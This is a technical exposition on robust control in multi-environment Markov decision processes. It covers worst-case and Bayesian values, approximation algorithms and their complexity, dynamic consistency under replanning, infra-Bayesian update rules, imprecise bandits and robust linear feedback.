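| Largest lead the counter can record | Internal states | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.703 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.778 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.803 |
| 5 | 11 | 0.814 |
| No limit | infinitely many | 0.815 |

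When the player can stop at will, it guesses on reaching a lead of 7 and never needs to record a larger one. Here it must keep playing, and the lead may shrink. If type 1 is ahead by nine cards and the next six are all of type 2, type 1 still leads by three, but a counter capped at 5 would wrongly show type 2 ahead by one.

No finite-memory policy can avoid such mistakes altogether. Take a deterministic policy with k internal states and deal it more than k cards of type 1, followed only by cards of type 2. During the first k cards of type 2, some internal state must occur twice, and from then on the internal states repeat in a cycle. The policy is therefore in the same internal state at one moment when type 1 is ahead and at a much later one when type 2 is ahead. It makes the same guess at both, so it goes against the evidence at least once. (For a randomised policy, the same argument applies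 to the set of internal states it might be in.)

Each of the two moments has a positive probability of being the one when the policy must guess, so correcting the mistake would raise the sum of the success probabilities in the two environments. That sum must therefore be below 2 × 0.815, which means the policy succeeds with probability less than 0.815 in at least one environment. Raskin and Sankur use this argument about the sum for their own example.

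The designer can make the shortfall as small as desired, because a very large lead is unlikely to build up and then disappear before the controller must guess. Raskin and Sankur prove that, for two environments, finite-memory policies can approximate any success probabilities an infinite-memory policy achieves. Chatterjee and colleagues extend this to any finite number of environments.

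## Computing the worst-case value from the least favourable prior

The algorithms for almost-sure and limit-sure success determine whether the worst-case value is 1, but they don't compute the value when it is below 1. Bordais and Raskin compute it through a different problem, in which the controller starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the environments, and tries to maximise its average probability of success under that prior.

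In Raskin's two-action example, where each action works in only one environment, a deterministic policy guarantees a success probability of 0 against an adversary, and a coin toss guarantees 1/2. If chance instead picks each environment with probability 1/2, every policy succeeds half the time, including always playing a, so the controller has no reason to randomise.

The same is true for every prior and every MEMDP. A randomised policy's average success is an average over the results of its own coin tosses, so some fixed sequence of results does at least as well. This argument doesn't work for the worst case, because the results that help in one environment may hurt in another.

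For a prior b, the *Bayesian value* is the highest average success probability that policies can attain or approach:

V(b) = sup over policies σ of Σ b(e) P(σ, e),

where the sum runs over environments. If environment 1 has probability x in the two-action example, V is the larger of x and 1 − x. Its lowest point is at x = 1/2, where it equals the worst-case value of 1/2. Bordais and Raskin prove that this holds for every MEMDP:

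worst-case value = min over priors b of V(b).

A prior at which V is lowest is *least favourable*.

### Why the two values are equal

A policy that succeeds with probability at least v in every environment also succeeds with probability at least v on average under any prior b. The worst-case value therefore can't exceed V(b) for any b.

For the other direction, we represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are its success probabilities in each environment. In the two-action example, these points form the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The set of points is always convex, because a controller can choose randomly between two policies at the start, which gives a point between theirs.

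Let v be the worst-case value. No policy has every coordinate above v, so the set of points doesn't meet the region where every coordinate exceeds v. Both sets are convex, so a hyperplane separates them. This means there are weights b(e) for which the weighted sum of the coordinates is never higher for a policy than for a point in the region. No weight can be negative, because coordinates in the region can be arbitrarily large, so the weights can be rescaled to form a prior. The region contains points arbitrarily close to (v, …, v), whose weighted sum is v, so no policy averages more than v under this prior.

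This is a version of von Neumann's minimax theorem. Bordais and Raskin cite a form that allows one player infinitely many options if the other has only finitely many. This form applies here because the controller has infinitely many policies and the adversary has finitely many environments.

A controller that draws a policy at the start has to remember which one it drew. In the last step, Bordais and Raskin convert it into a history-dependent policy, which randomises afresh after each history. At each step, the controller works out how likely it is to have drawn each policy, given the actions so far, and uses these likelihoods as weights to average the policies' probabilities for each action. It then plays each action with its average probability. The transition probabilities cancel when the weights are calculated, so the controller doesn't need to know the environment.

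The theorem can fail when there are infinitely many environments. In one version of the example with the door that the controller can push or turn back from, there is one environment where the door never opens and turning back leads to the target. In the others, turning back is fatal and each push opens the door with a fixed probability, which is 1/2 in the first of them, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. Any prior puts almost all its weight on finitely many environments, so a controller that pushes for long enough and then turns back succeeds with average probability as close to 1 as desired. Hence V(b) = 1 for every prior b.

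The worst-case value is only 1/2. If the door never opens, the controller succeeds with probability q, the probability that it eventually turns back. If the door can open but is stiff enough, a controller that would have turned back from a locked door almost always turns back before this one opens, so its overall success probability is at most slightly above 1 − q. Either q or 1 − q is at most 1/2, so no controller can guarantee more than 1/2. The controller can guarantee exactly 1/2 by tossing a coin once to decide whether to turn back immediately or push forever.

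### From the least favourable prior to a robust policy

An optimal policy for the least favourable prior is not necessarily robust. In the two-action example, "always play a" is optimal for the uniform prior but guarantees only 0.

In one version of the card game, the player must guess the deck after a single draw. Three of the five cards in deck 1 are type 1, and three of the four cards in deck 2 are type 2. The least favourable prior gives deck 1 probability 15/23, or about 0.652.

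| Policy | Deck 1 | Deck 2 | Worst case | Average under this prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess type 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.652 |
| Guess the type drawn | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.652 |
| As above, but after type 2 guess type 1 with probability 3/23 | 0.652 | 0.652 | 0.652 | 0.652 |
| Always guess type 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.348 |

Three of these policies are optimal for the prior, but only one attains the worst-case value. Under this prior, drawing a card of type 2 makes the two decks equally likely, because 15/23 × 2/5 and 8/23 × 3/4 are both 6/23. Either guess is then equally good on average. The robust policy chooses between them with exactly the probabilities that equalise its success in the two decks. (Bordais and Raskin use the same decks but give a worst-case value of 2/3 and a least favourable prior of 5/9. This appears to be a slip, since the Bayesian value at 15/23 is lower than 2/3.)

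A policy that attains the worst-case value is optimal for a least favourable prior, because its average value under that prior is at least the worst-case value and no policy can average more. To find such a policy, it is enough to search mixtures of policies that are optimal for that prior. With k environments, a mixture of k policies suffices, by a standard result on games in which one player has k options. The controller can draw one of these policies at the start and remember which, so the mixture has finite memory if each policy does. When no policy attains the value exactly, the same construction works with policies that come close to it.

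For any prior b that gives every environment positive probability, V(b) is 1 exactly when the worst-case value is 1. For example, suppose the least likely environment has probability 0.01. If a policy fails with probability 0.0001 on average, it fails with probability at most 0.01 in each environment, because a higher failure probability in any one of them would push the average above 0.0001. The PSPACE-completeness results for almost-sure and limit-sure success therefore also hold for a known prior.

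### How the belief changes

A controller with a prior can summarise the history in a *belief*, which is the prior updated by Bayes' rule. When action a takes the run from s to s′, the new belief is

b′(i) = b(i) pᵢ(s, a, s′) / Σ b(j) pⱼ(s, a, s′),

where the sum runs over environments j. The current state and the belief are all the controller needs to choose its next action. The belief contains more information than the knowledge set K, which only lists the environments whose probability is still above 0.

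In the original card game, the more common type comes up with probability 2/3. Bordais and Raskin start from a prior of 1/4 for environment 1 and 3/4 for environment 2. If the first card is of type 2, the calculation is as follows:

| | Prior | Chance of a type 2 card | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/7 |
| Environment 2 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 6/12 | 6/7 |

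Dividing the products by their sum, 7/12, gives the new belief. A card of type 1 would instead have given 2/5 and 3/5. The odds start at 3 to 1 in favour of environment 2. Each card of type 2 doubles these odds and each card of type 1 halves them.

The odds can take infinitely many values in a long game, so a program can't list every belief, but it doesn't have to distinguish beliefs that are nearly the same. If two beliefs differ by moving a total probability of η from some environments to others, every policy's average success, and therefore the Bayesian value, differs by at most η, because a policy's success probability in each environment lies between 0 and 1. The algorithm can therefore drop an environment that has become unlikely and give its probability to another, which changes the value by at most the probability moved.

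Suppose the algorithm drops an environment once its probability falls below 1 per cent. If environment 1 starts with probability 1/4 and environment 2 with 3/4, the algorithm drops environment 1 when type 2 leads by six cards, and environment 2 when type 1 leads by nine. Only 14 beliefs lie between these limits. In the version where the game can force the player to guess, an exactly optimal policy needs infinitely many internal states, but a policy whose only states are these 14 beliefs and two final verdicts loses at most 0.01 on average.

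The belief also stays the same whenever the controller takes an action that has the same transition probabilities in all the environments still possible. Only *distinguishing* actions, whose probabilities differ between those environments, can change it, so the controller may visit thousands of states between two such actions without producing a new belief.

### Why some environment becomes unlikely

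Dropping unlikely environments helps much only if the belief soon moves away from the middle, as it does in the card game. There, the lead of the more common type grows by 1/3 of a card per draw on average, so the base-2 logarithm of the odds in favour of the wrong environment falls by 1/3 per draw on average.

Bordais and Raskin show that something similar happens in every MEMDP. Whenever an action distinguishes a wrong environment from the true one, either it has a fixed chance of ruling the wrong one out, or the log-odds in favour of the wrong one fall on average by at least a fixed amount. This follows from the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means. The observations aren't independent, because the controller chooses each action based on what it has seen, so Hoeffding's inequality can't be applied directly to finish the proof. Bordais and Raskin therefore adapt the proof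 of Hoeffding's inequality, using only the fact that the average fall has the same lower bound after every history.

They conclude that for every ε > 0 there is a number m such that, whatever the controller does, it has probability at most ε of taking m distinguishing actions while every environment's probability stays above ε.

### The approximation algorithm

The algorithm receives a belief, a permitted error and a counter that starts at m. It works as follows:

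1. If only one environment remains, solve it as an ordinary MDP.
2. If the least likely environment has a very small probability, or the counter has reached 0, drop that environment, reset the counter and start again with the shorter list.
3. Otherwise, for each distinguishing action and each state it might lead to, update the belief and call the algorithm on the result. Lower the counter by 1, or reset it if the observation has ruled out an environment.
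4. Replace each distinguishing action with a lottery that wins with the average of the probabilities from step 3 and otherwise loses. Solve the resulting MDP.

The fourth step works because the remaining actions all have the same probabilities in every environment, so the model is now an ordinary MDP. If the counter reaches 0 while every environment is still fairly likely, dropping one may be a bad mistake, but the choice of m makes this rare enough to keep the error within the permitted limit.

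Raskin describes the same idea in terms of a finite MDP whose states each pair an original state with a rounded belief. For a fixed number of environments, the memory a policy needs to come within ε of the Bayesian value grows only polynomially in 1/ε.

To obtain the worst-case value, Bordais and Raskin run the algorithm on a grid of priors and take the lowest result. Since V changes no faster than the prior, the lowest result on a fine enough grid is close to the true minimum. The grid can be large, with about 296,000 priors for three environments and a precision of 1/128. The algorithm can process them one at a time, so a larger grid takes more time but not more memory.

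With two environments, the prior is a single number x, which allows a quicker search. Each policy's average success is a straight line in x. V is the upper boundary of these lines, so it is convex, and any local minimum is also the global minimum. By comparing V at a few points, the search can discard a third of the interval in each round, and it reaches a precision of 1/128 in at most 14 rounds.

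### How much computation the value takes

The algorithm solves the *gap problem*. Given a threshold α and a precision ε, it must answer yes if the value is at least α and no if the value is at most α − ε. If the value lies strictly between α − ε and α, either answer is acceptable.

Bordais and Raskin prove that the gap problem is in PSPACE if probabilities are written in unary, where a denominator of 1,000 takes 1,000 symbols. For probabilities written in binary, they prove an exponential bound on memory. The notation matters because 20 binary digits are enough to describe two environments whose probabilities differ by about one in a million. Telling these apart takes a very large number of observations, and the number of nested calls grows with the number of observations. Both bounds hold for the Bayesian value and the worst-case value.

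For the worst-case value, this improves on the method of Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), which needs doubly exponential memory (an exponential of an exponential). They first bound the size of a finite-memory policy that comes close enough to the value. They then write the claim that such a policy exists as a formula about real numbers, whose length depends on that bound.

An efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist even for a small number of environments. Raskin and Sankur proved in 2014 that the gap problem for the worst-case value is NP-hard with two environments and unary probabilities. Bordais and Raskin use their search over x to transfer this result to the Bayesian value. If a program could approximate V in polynomial time, a small number of calls to it would approximate the worst-case value in polynomial time too. For unary probabilities, the complexity of the gap problem therefore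 lies between NP-hard and PSPACE. By contrast, limit-sure success with two environments can be decided in polynomial time.

According to Raskin, nobody knows whether any algorithm can decide the exact problem of whether the value is at least α, for either the worst-case or the Bayesian value, even for reachability. The value may be irrational even when all the probabilities in the model are rational, which is one complication. In the card game with a 10 per cent chance of a forced guess, for example, it is 1/2 + 5/(6√7). In a single known environment with rational probabilities, the value is always rational because it solves a system of linear equations.

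### Hidden information that never changes

No algorithm can solve the gap problem for reachability in general POMDPs. MEMDPs are easier because the only hidden information, the index of the environment, never changes.

Suppose the hidden information is instead the position of a switch, which flips with probability 0.1 at every step. A controller that knows the switch is up can only be 90 per cent sure one step later, unless it receives new evidence. If the algorithm drops the possibility that the switch is down, that possibility returns at the next step, so the algorithm would have to drop it repeatedly, adding to the error each time. In a MEMDP with k environments, by contrast, the algorithm can drop at most k − 1 environments in a run.

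The frozen index also reduces the computation needed for each update. Raskin notes that in a MEMDP the time to update a belief grows with the number of environments, while in a general POMDP it grows with the square of the number of states. He gives the example of a recommender system that sorts customers into groups, each with its own pattern of behaviour. The system only has to keep one probability per group, and the group sizes could provide the prior.

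Bordais and Raskin look for the widest class of POMDPs with this advantage. They call a POMDP *Dirac-preserving* if a controller that knows the current state will also know the next one after seeing the next observation. (A Dirac distribution puts all its probability on a single outcome.) Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) independently define the same class in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* and prove that an algorithm can approximate the highest probability of reaching the target to any precision.

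Besides MEMDPs with a prior, Fijalkow and colleagues include the episodic version of the Tiger problem. A player listens at two doors, sometimes mishearing, to find out which one hides a tiger, and the game ends when the player opens a door. In the classical version, opening a door moves the tiger behind a random door and the game continues, so the player loses any certainty it had gained.

Bordais and Raskin prove that a POMDP is Dirac-preserving exactly when the expected *entropy* of the belief never increases. Entropy measures uncertainty and is 0 for a certain belief and highest for a uniform one. The prior of 1/4 and 3/4 has an entropy of 0.81 bits. A card of type 2, drawn with probability 7/12, lowers it to 0.59. A card of type 1, drawn with probability 5/12, raises it to 0.97 because it brings the probabilities of the two environments closer together. A single observation can therefore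 leave the controller less certain, but the average entropy after one draw falls to 0.75.

Checking whether a POMDP belongs to the class takes polynomial time, because a program can go through every combination of state, action and observation. If the POMDP belongs to the class and its observations show whether the run has met its requirement, Bordais and Raskin can convert it into a MEMDP with the same value, though the MEMDP may be exponentially larger. Consider a robot that doesn't know where it started but whose moves always succeed. Each possible starting cell becomes an environment, and each state of the MEMDP lists where the robot would be now for every starting cell. With ten possible starting cells on a map of 100 cells, there could be as many as 100¹⁰ such lists.

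### Hidden states and a hidden environment

The controller may be unsure of both the environment and the current state. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) studies finite lists of POMDPs that share their states, actions and observations but may differ in their transition probabilities, their rewards and how the observations depend on the state. Such a list can arise when several experts disagree about how to model a problem, and the controller needs one policy that does well whichever expert is right.

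Bovy and colleagues show that these models are a special case of POMDPs in which an adversary chooses the initial belief from a known set. If the hidden state includes the environment's index, choosing an environment means choosing where the run starts. They give exact and approximate algorithms for the worst-case reward and test them on standard POMDP problems extended to several environments. According to Bordais and Raskin, Bovy and colleagues also prove that the worst-case value equals the Bayesian value under the least favourable prior when rewards are discounted or end after a fixed number of steps.

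For reachability without a deadline, the equality doesn't help compute the value. Even a list with one member can be any POMDP, and no algorithm can approximate the value of every POMDP.

The problem becomes solvable again when the number of steps is fixed, because only finitely many histories are possible. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Cano and colleagues, 2026) shows that computing the worst-case reward is then in PSPACE, as it is for a single POMDP. By this measure, letting an adversary choose among finitely many models makes the problem no harder. Raskin reports that the problem is PSPACE-complete and that the paper's algorithm outperformed the previous best in experiments.

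## Replanning against the worst case after each observation

A controller with a single prior can recompute its plan after every observation without doing worse, because the plan that was best at the start remains best for the rest of the run. But a controller that replans against the worst case after each observation can do worse than if it had kept its original plan. Even if it remembers the whole run and applies Bayes' rule correctly, it can do no better than a controller that remembers nothing.

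Raskin's six-state example shows this if the first move becomes slightly unreliable. Suppose it leads from s to t with probability 0.9 in environment 1 and 0.1 in environment 2, and otherwise to u. At v, action b still leads to the target in environment 1 and action a in environment 2. The plan "play b after t and a after u" succeeds with probability 0.9 in both environments. No plan guarantees more, because the controller's choice after each observation adds at most 0.9 to the sum of the two success probabilities, so the sum is at most 1.8.

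Now take a controller that doesn't want to commit to a prior and therefore keeps all of them. If x is the prior probability of environment 1, its probability after t is

0.9x / (0.9x + 0.1(1 − x)).

This fraction runs from 0 to 1 as x does, so after the controller updates every prior, its set of beliefs is still the set of all beliefs. When it solves the worst-case problem again at v, it therefore tosses a coin, as a memoryless controller would. It does the same after u, so its success probability drops from 0.9 to 0.5.

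A belief of 1/2 makes the controller toss a coin. That belief comes from a prior of 0.1 after t and a prior of 0.9 after u. The controller therefore guards against a different prior after each observation, although a fixed adversary could never use both.

In the original example, the first move is fully reliable, so it rules out one environment and replanning works perfectly. If the first move instead indicates the wrong environment once in a million runs, the original plan fails once in a million runs, but the replanning controller goes back to tossing a coin.

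A narrower set of priors delays learning but doesn't prevent it. With priors on environment 1 from 0.01 to 0.99, the beliefs after observing t range from 0.08 to 0.999, so the controller still tosses a coin. If it could observe the first move three times and saw t each time, its lowest belief in environment 1 would be 0.88, and it would play b.

Replanning does even worse in the card game with unlimited draws. Guessing at once guarantees 1/2, while drawing until one type leads by seven guarantees over 0.99, so the controller draws a card. Its set of beliefs is then the same as before, so it draws another, and it never guesses. A controller that foresees its own replanning knows that any later guess will be a coin toss, so it gains nothing by drawing and can guarantee only 1/2.

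### Dynamic consistency

The replanning controller violates *dynamic consistency*. *Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) defines this property for two plans that agree up to the present. If the decision maker will rank the first plan at least as high as the second whatever it observes next, it must already do so now. After t, the controller prefers a coin toss, which guarantees 1/2, to playing b, which guarantees 0. After u, it prefers a coin toss to playing a. At the start, however, it prefers the plan of playing b after t and a after u to the plan of tossing a coin after either observation.

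Epstein and Schneider study decision makers who judge a plan by its lowest expected discounted utility over a set of priors. They prove that, under standard axioms for such preferences, dynamic consistency holds exactly when the set is rectangular and the decision maker updates each prior by Bayes' rule. Their theorem assumes that every prior assigns positive probability to every possible event. The example with priors from 0.01 to 0.99 meets this condition.

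Rectangularity here concerns what the decision maker may observe over time. Take the probabilities of the next observation from one prior, and the beliefs after each possible observation from any other priors, which may differ from one observation to the next. In a rectangular set, every such combination is also a member. The decision maker can then find the worst case one step at a time:

V(now) = u + β min over p of Σ p(o) V(after o),

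where u is the present utility, β is the discount factor, o is the next observation and p ranges over the permitted probabilities for it. The worst case computed after an observation is then part of the worst case computed at the start, so the two calculations can't conflict.

The controller's set of priors isn't rectangular. It has no single prior that gives a belief of 1/2 both after t and after u.

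### What it costs to enlarge the set

Every set of priors has a smallest rectangular set that contains it, so adding priors can always make a controller consistent. In the example, the enlarged set includes the possibility that environment 2 is active after t and environment 1 after u. This effectively lets the adversary choose again at v, so the best guarantee is once more 1/2. The controller no longer changes its plan, because it now plans from the start to toss a coin.

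Epstein and Schneider show the same cost with a version of Ellsberg's urn, a well-known thought experiment about unknown probabilities. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, and the decision maker believes that between 15 and 45 are blue. Someone draws a ball and first reveals only whether it is green. The decision maker compares a bet that wins on red or green with one that wins on blue or green. These are the lowest chances of winning:

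| | Red or green | Blue or green |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| After learning that the ball is green | 1 | 1 |
| After learning that it isn't green | 2/5 | 1/3 |
| At the start, with the enlarged set | 1/2 | 4/9 |

At the start, "blue or green" looks better because exactly 60 balls win. If the ball isn't green, the bet on red looks better, and if it is green, the two bets are equal. The enlarged set removes this conflict by reversing the first preference. It lets the probability of red range from 1/5 to 5/9, as if the urn could contain anywhere from 18 to 50 red balls, although it is known to contain 30.

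Whether a set needs enlarging depends on the order in which information arrives. If the first announcement were whether the ball is red, the original set would already be rectangular.

Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, describe the enlargement as adding experts to a panel until the panel's opinions form a rectangular set. In the two-environment example, the new experts would believe that the environment depends on the first move, which none of the original experts believed.

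Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency is problematic in the urn example, but argue that it is natural in much of economics, where people often describe their uncertainty one step at a time. For example, an investor may think that a price will rise at each step with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, whatever has happened before. The resulting set of priors is already rectangular. They also distinguish the models that a decision maker considers possible from the set of priors used to evaluate plans, which can be larger because it reflects reasoning backwards from the end. This may be a reasonable account of an investor's preferences, but a controller that knows its environment is fixed would still give up a guarantee of 0.9 for one of 0.5.

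Evaluating plans one step at a time also restricts attitudes to uncertainty in a wider class of models. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) shows that, under a standard monotonicity condition, evaluating plans this way implies constant absolute ambiguity aversion. Roughly, making the decision maker better off by the same amount in every case doesn't change its aversion to unknown probabilities.

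A weaker requirement is that only the plan chosen at the start must remain optimal. Epstein and Schneider find that this holds in the robust control models of the economists Hansen and Sargent, which use sets of priors that aren't rectangular. They object that behaviour in these models can depend on events that never happened. Two consumers may have the same wealth and face the same prices from now on, yet make different choices because they would have faced different prices in a branch that didn't occur.

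### Keeping track of the branches not taken

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making, builds this kind of dependence into its update rule. Appel and Kosoy, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa, presented it in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). They start from the premise that the real world is too complex for any learner's hypotheses to include an exact model of it. A hypothesis might instead describe only some regularities, such as "every other bit is 0", and leave everything else to an adversary, which they call Murphy.

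The theory represents each environment by a pair (m, r). Here m is a *measure*, which resembles a probability distribution except that its total can be below 1. It gives the probability of each way the run could continue, multiplied by the probability of what the controller has already observed. The number r is the expected reward from the branches that the observations have ruled out, assuming that the controller would have followed its plan there. If m(f) is the expected reward of a continuation f under m, the score of f in that environment is m(f) + r. The controller chooses the continuation with the highest worst-case score. An *infradistribution*, the theory's counterpart of a probability distribution, is a closed, convex set of such pairs that meets some further technical conditions.

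After an observation, the controller updates every pair in three steps:

1. Delete the runs that the observation rules out from m, without rescaling the rest.
2. Add the expected reward of the deleted runs to r.
3. Subtract one constant from every r, then divide every m and r by another, so that the worst-case score is 0 if every remaining run earns 0, and 1 if every remaining run earns 1.

In the two-environment example, suppose that the plan is to play b after t and a after u, and that the controller has just observed t. If it now plays b with probability q, the scores before the third step are:

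| | Probability of t | Success from the u branch (r) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 0 = 0 | 0.9q |
| Environment 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.1(1 − q) + 0.9 |

The worst-case score is always the one in environment 1, which is highest at q = 1. The controller therefore plays b, as planned, and its guarantee is still 0.9.

For the third step, the worst-case score is 0 if every continuation fails and 0.9 if every continuation succeeds, so there is nothing to subtract and we only divide by 0.9. Environment 1 then has a total measure of 1 and r = 0, and environment 2 has a total measure of 1/9 and r = 1. This step doesn't affect the choice of action, because it changes all the scores in the same way.

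Without r, the rule would do worse than a coin toss. The scores would be 0.9q and 0.1(1 − q), and the controller would equalise them by playing b with probability 0.1. It would go against the evidence after u too, so its overall probability of success would be 0.18. Because the measures are unscaled, scores are low in the environment where the observation was unlikely, and the worst-case calculation concentrates on that environment. Including r, the value of the other branch, corrects this.

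The complete rule preserves the original plan in general because, before the third step, m(f) + r is the expected reward of the whole plan as seen from the start. If another continuation had a higher worst-case score, a plan using it would have been better than the original.

The rule can matter even when an observation gives no information about which environment is active. In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa, the controller sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". In the COPY environment, the controller earns 1 if it names the result and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 if the coin shows tails, whatever it says. If the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

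Saying "tails" when the coin shows tails is clearly right, since it helps in COPY and makes no difference in REVERSE HEADS. Suppose that the coin shows heads. If the controller ignores the other branch, the two answers look equally good, because each earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. But the tails branch contributed 0.5 in COPY and only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Including these amounts gives:

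| Answer to heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The controller should say "tails", because it has more to make up for in REVERSE HEADS.

If the controller had instead planned to say "heads" when the coin shows tails, that branch would have contributed nothing in COPY. Saying "heads" would then guarantee 0.25 and saying "tails" would guarantee 0. Two controllers with the same observations can therefore give different answers because they had different plans for a situation that didn't arise. Epstein and Schneider object to this dependence in robust control, but it is necessary for a controller judged by its guarantee over the whole run, because that guarantee covers both branches.

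The controller could get the same guarantee by storing its original plan and following it. The update rule lets it replan from a shorter summary. In the examples here, it needs only the current state and, for each environment, the probability of the history and the value of the other branches. To compute that value, however, it has to know what it would have done in those branches.

### Learning when the adversary keeps some freedom

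*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), a later paper on infra-Bayesianism, studies how quickly a learner can discover which hypothesis is true when each hypothesis still leaves some choices to an adversary. The setting has no changing states. Each arm, or action, has a fixed *credal set*, which is a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. In each round, the learner chooses an arm, and the adversary then picks any distribution from that arm's set. The learner observes an outcome drawn from that distribution, and the outcome determines its reward. The learner doesn't know the credal sets, only a class of hypotheses about which arm has which set.

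This setting combines a fixed adversary with a per-step one. The credal sets never change, so past outcomes can help identify them. The adversary can choose a new distribution from a set each round, so there may be nothing to learn beyond the sets themselves. A learner that knew the sets could play the arm with the best worst case every round without memory.

Unlike the earlier definition, Kosoy's definition of regret compares the learner's total reward over N rounds with N times the value of the game. The value is the expected reward per round that a learner could guarantee if it knew the credal sets. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9, and another gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. The value is 0.5, so always choosing the second arm gives zero regret, even if the first would have given a reward 90 per cent of the time.

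For ordinary bandits, where each arm has a single distribution, Kosoy quotes a standard bound for the *upper confidence bound* (UCB) algorithm. UCB chooses the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, which is its average reward so far plus a margin that shrinks as the learner tries the arm more often. With K arms and rewards between −1 and 1, its expected regret is at most

8√(KN ln N) + 3K.

For two arms, this is about 0.34 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.04 per round over a million. No algorithm can do much better in every environment, since every policy has regret of at least √(KN)/10 in some environment.

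Kosoy extends UCB to credal sets with an algorithm called IUCB and proves an upper bound on its regret for classes of hypotheses that resemble *linear bandits*. In a linear bandit, each arm is a list of D numbers and its expected reward is a fixed but unknown weighted sum of them. A separate bound covers cases with a clear gap between the best arm and the others. Kosoy also proves lower bounds for some special cases. Ordinary linear bandits are a special case of the new setting, and their worst-case regret is known to grow at least in proportion to D√N, so no algorithm for the whole setting can guarantee slower growth.

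Appel and Kosoy take up a more general question in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). A hypothesis M again assigns a set of outcome distributions to each action, and the class of hypotheses must be compact. Their analysis uses a *decision-estimation coefficient*, which measures how much regret a learner may suffer while it still can't tell the hypotheses apart. The learner picks a probability distribution over actions to make this regret small. An opponent then picks a distribution over hypotheses to make it large, but may only use hypotheses that are hard to distinguish from a reference model. The coefficient is the resulting expected value of

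(best guaranteed reward under M) − (reward of the chosen action under the reference model).

The "fuzzy" version requires the average squared distance between the reference model and the hypotheses to be at most ε². The opponent can therefore use a hypothesis at a squared distance of 2ε² if it assigns that hypothesis a probability of only 1/2, and the hypothesis then contributes half of its regret. A strict cutoff would exclude this hypothesis and so would not limit the regret if it were true. The fuzzy version therefore also limits regret under hypotheses that the learner could distinguish from the reference model fairly easily.

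These bandit results do not carry over directly to reaching a target. In a bandit, a bad choice affects only one round and the same arms are available in the next, so the average loss can shrink as the learner gains experience. But a controller that enters a dead end can no longer reach the target, whatever it has learned.

### Is the worst case the right standard?

Critics of infra-Bayesianism have asked why the controller should assume the worst when the world isn't trying to harm it. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy note that a controller that doesn't face a real adversary will do better than its guarantee. Kosoy's main defence is that planning for the worst case gives a kind of guarantee that planning for the best case can't. If the true environment satisfies a hypothesis that the controller can learn, a sufficiently patient controller gets at least the reward that the hypothesis guarantees.

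Minimising the largest regret is another candidate, and Kosoy replies that it is a special case of worst-case planning if hypotheses may depend on the reward. For finitely many environments, the conversion subtracts from the reward in each environment the best expected reward that a controller who knew the environment could get there. The worst-case score of a policy is then minus its largest regret. The theory can therefore express both standards, but this gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

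Another worry is that one disastrous possibility could dominate every decision. Suppose a gambler thinks a meteor might strike regardless of the gambler's actions. If the strike belongs to the same uncertainty set as the ordinary game, the worst case is always the meteor, and the gambler may neglect the game in favour of whatever is still worth doing before a strike. Infra-Bayesianism also allows the gambler to assign ordinary probabilities to hypotheses, such as 95 per cent to the ordinary game and 5 per cent to the meteor, with an adversary choosing the worst case within each. If every action has the same worst-case score under the meteor hypothesis, that hypothesis doesn't affect the choice. The designer has to decide which uncertainties get probabilities and which are left to the adversary, and the controller's behaviour can depend heavily on that decision.

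Weak evidence is harder to handle. Suppose another agent chooses every second bit of a sequence, and the controller suspects that it slightly favours 1. If the controller leaves these bits entirely to the adversary, it will never bet on them, even at very good odds, though a cautious person might still make a small bet. Kosoy points out that infradistributions can represent many degrees of caution, because each one corresponds to a concave rule for evaluating rewards, and such rules are a general way to model risk aversion. But a single infradistribution then has to represent both what the controller knows about the other agent and how cautious it wants to be, and it isn't clear that this is always possible.

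## A linear system whose parameters an adversary has chosen

Control engineers often describe a system by a linear equation instead of a table of transition probabilities. In the simplest case the state x is a real number, and the next state is

x′ = ax + bu + w,

where u is the controller's input and w is a disturbance. Suppose the controller knows a and the size of b, but not the sign of b. A fixed adversary chooses the sign before the run, and a per-step adversary chooses w. The controller sees x at every step and tries to keep it near 0.

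### Why linear feedback fails

The simplest memoryless policy is linear feedback, u = kx. Without disturbances, it multiplies the state at every step by a + bk for one sign of b and by a − bk for the other. The state shrinks only if the multiplier is below 1 in absolute value, but the larger of |a + bk| and |a − bk| is |a| + |bk|. So if |a| is at least 1, no single k shrinks the state for both signs.

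Adding memory to a linear controller doesn't solve the problem either. Rantzer (2025), in *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems*, notes that no linear controller with fixed coefficients stabilises the system for both signs of b when |a| > 1. For a > 1, this follows from the loop's characteristic polynomial, whose roots are the loop's growth factors. If z stands for a shift by one time step and the controller is u = (p(z)/q(z))x, the polynomial is (z − a)q(z) − bp(z). In a stable loop, every root is below 1 in size, so the polynomial is positive at every real z ≥ 1. But at z = a it equals −bp(a), which can't be positive for both signs of b.

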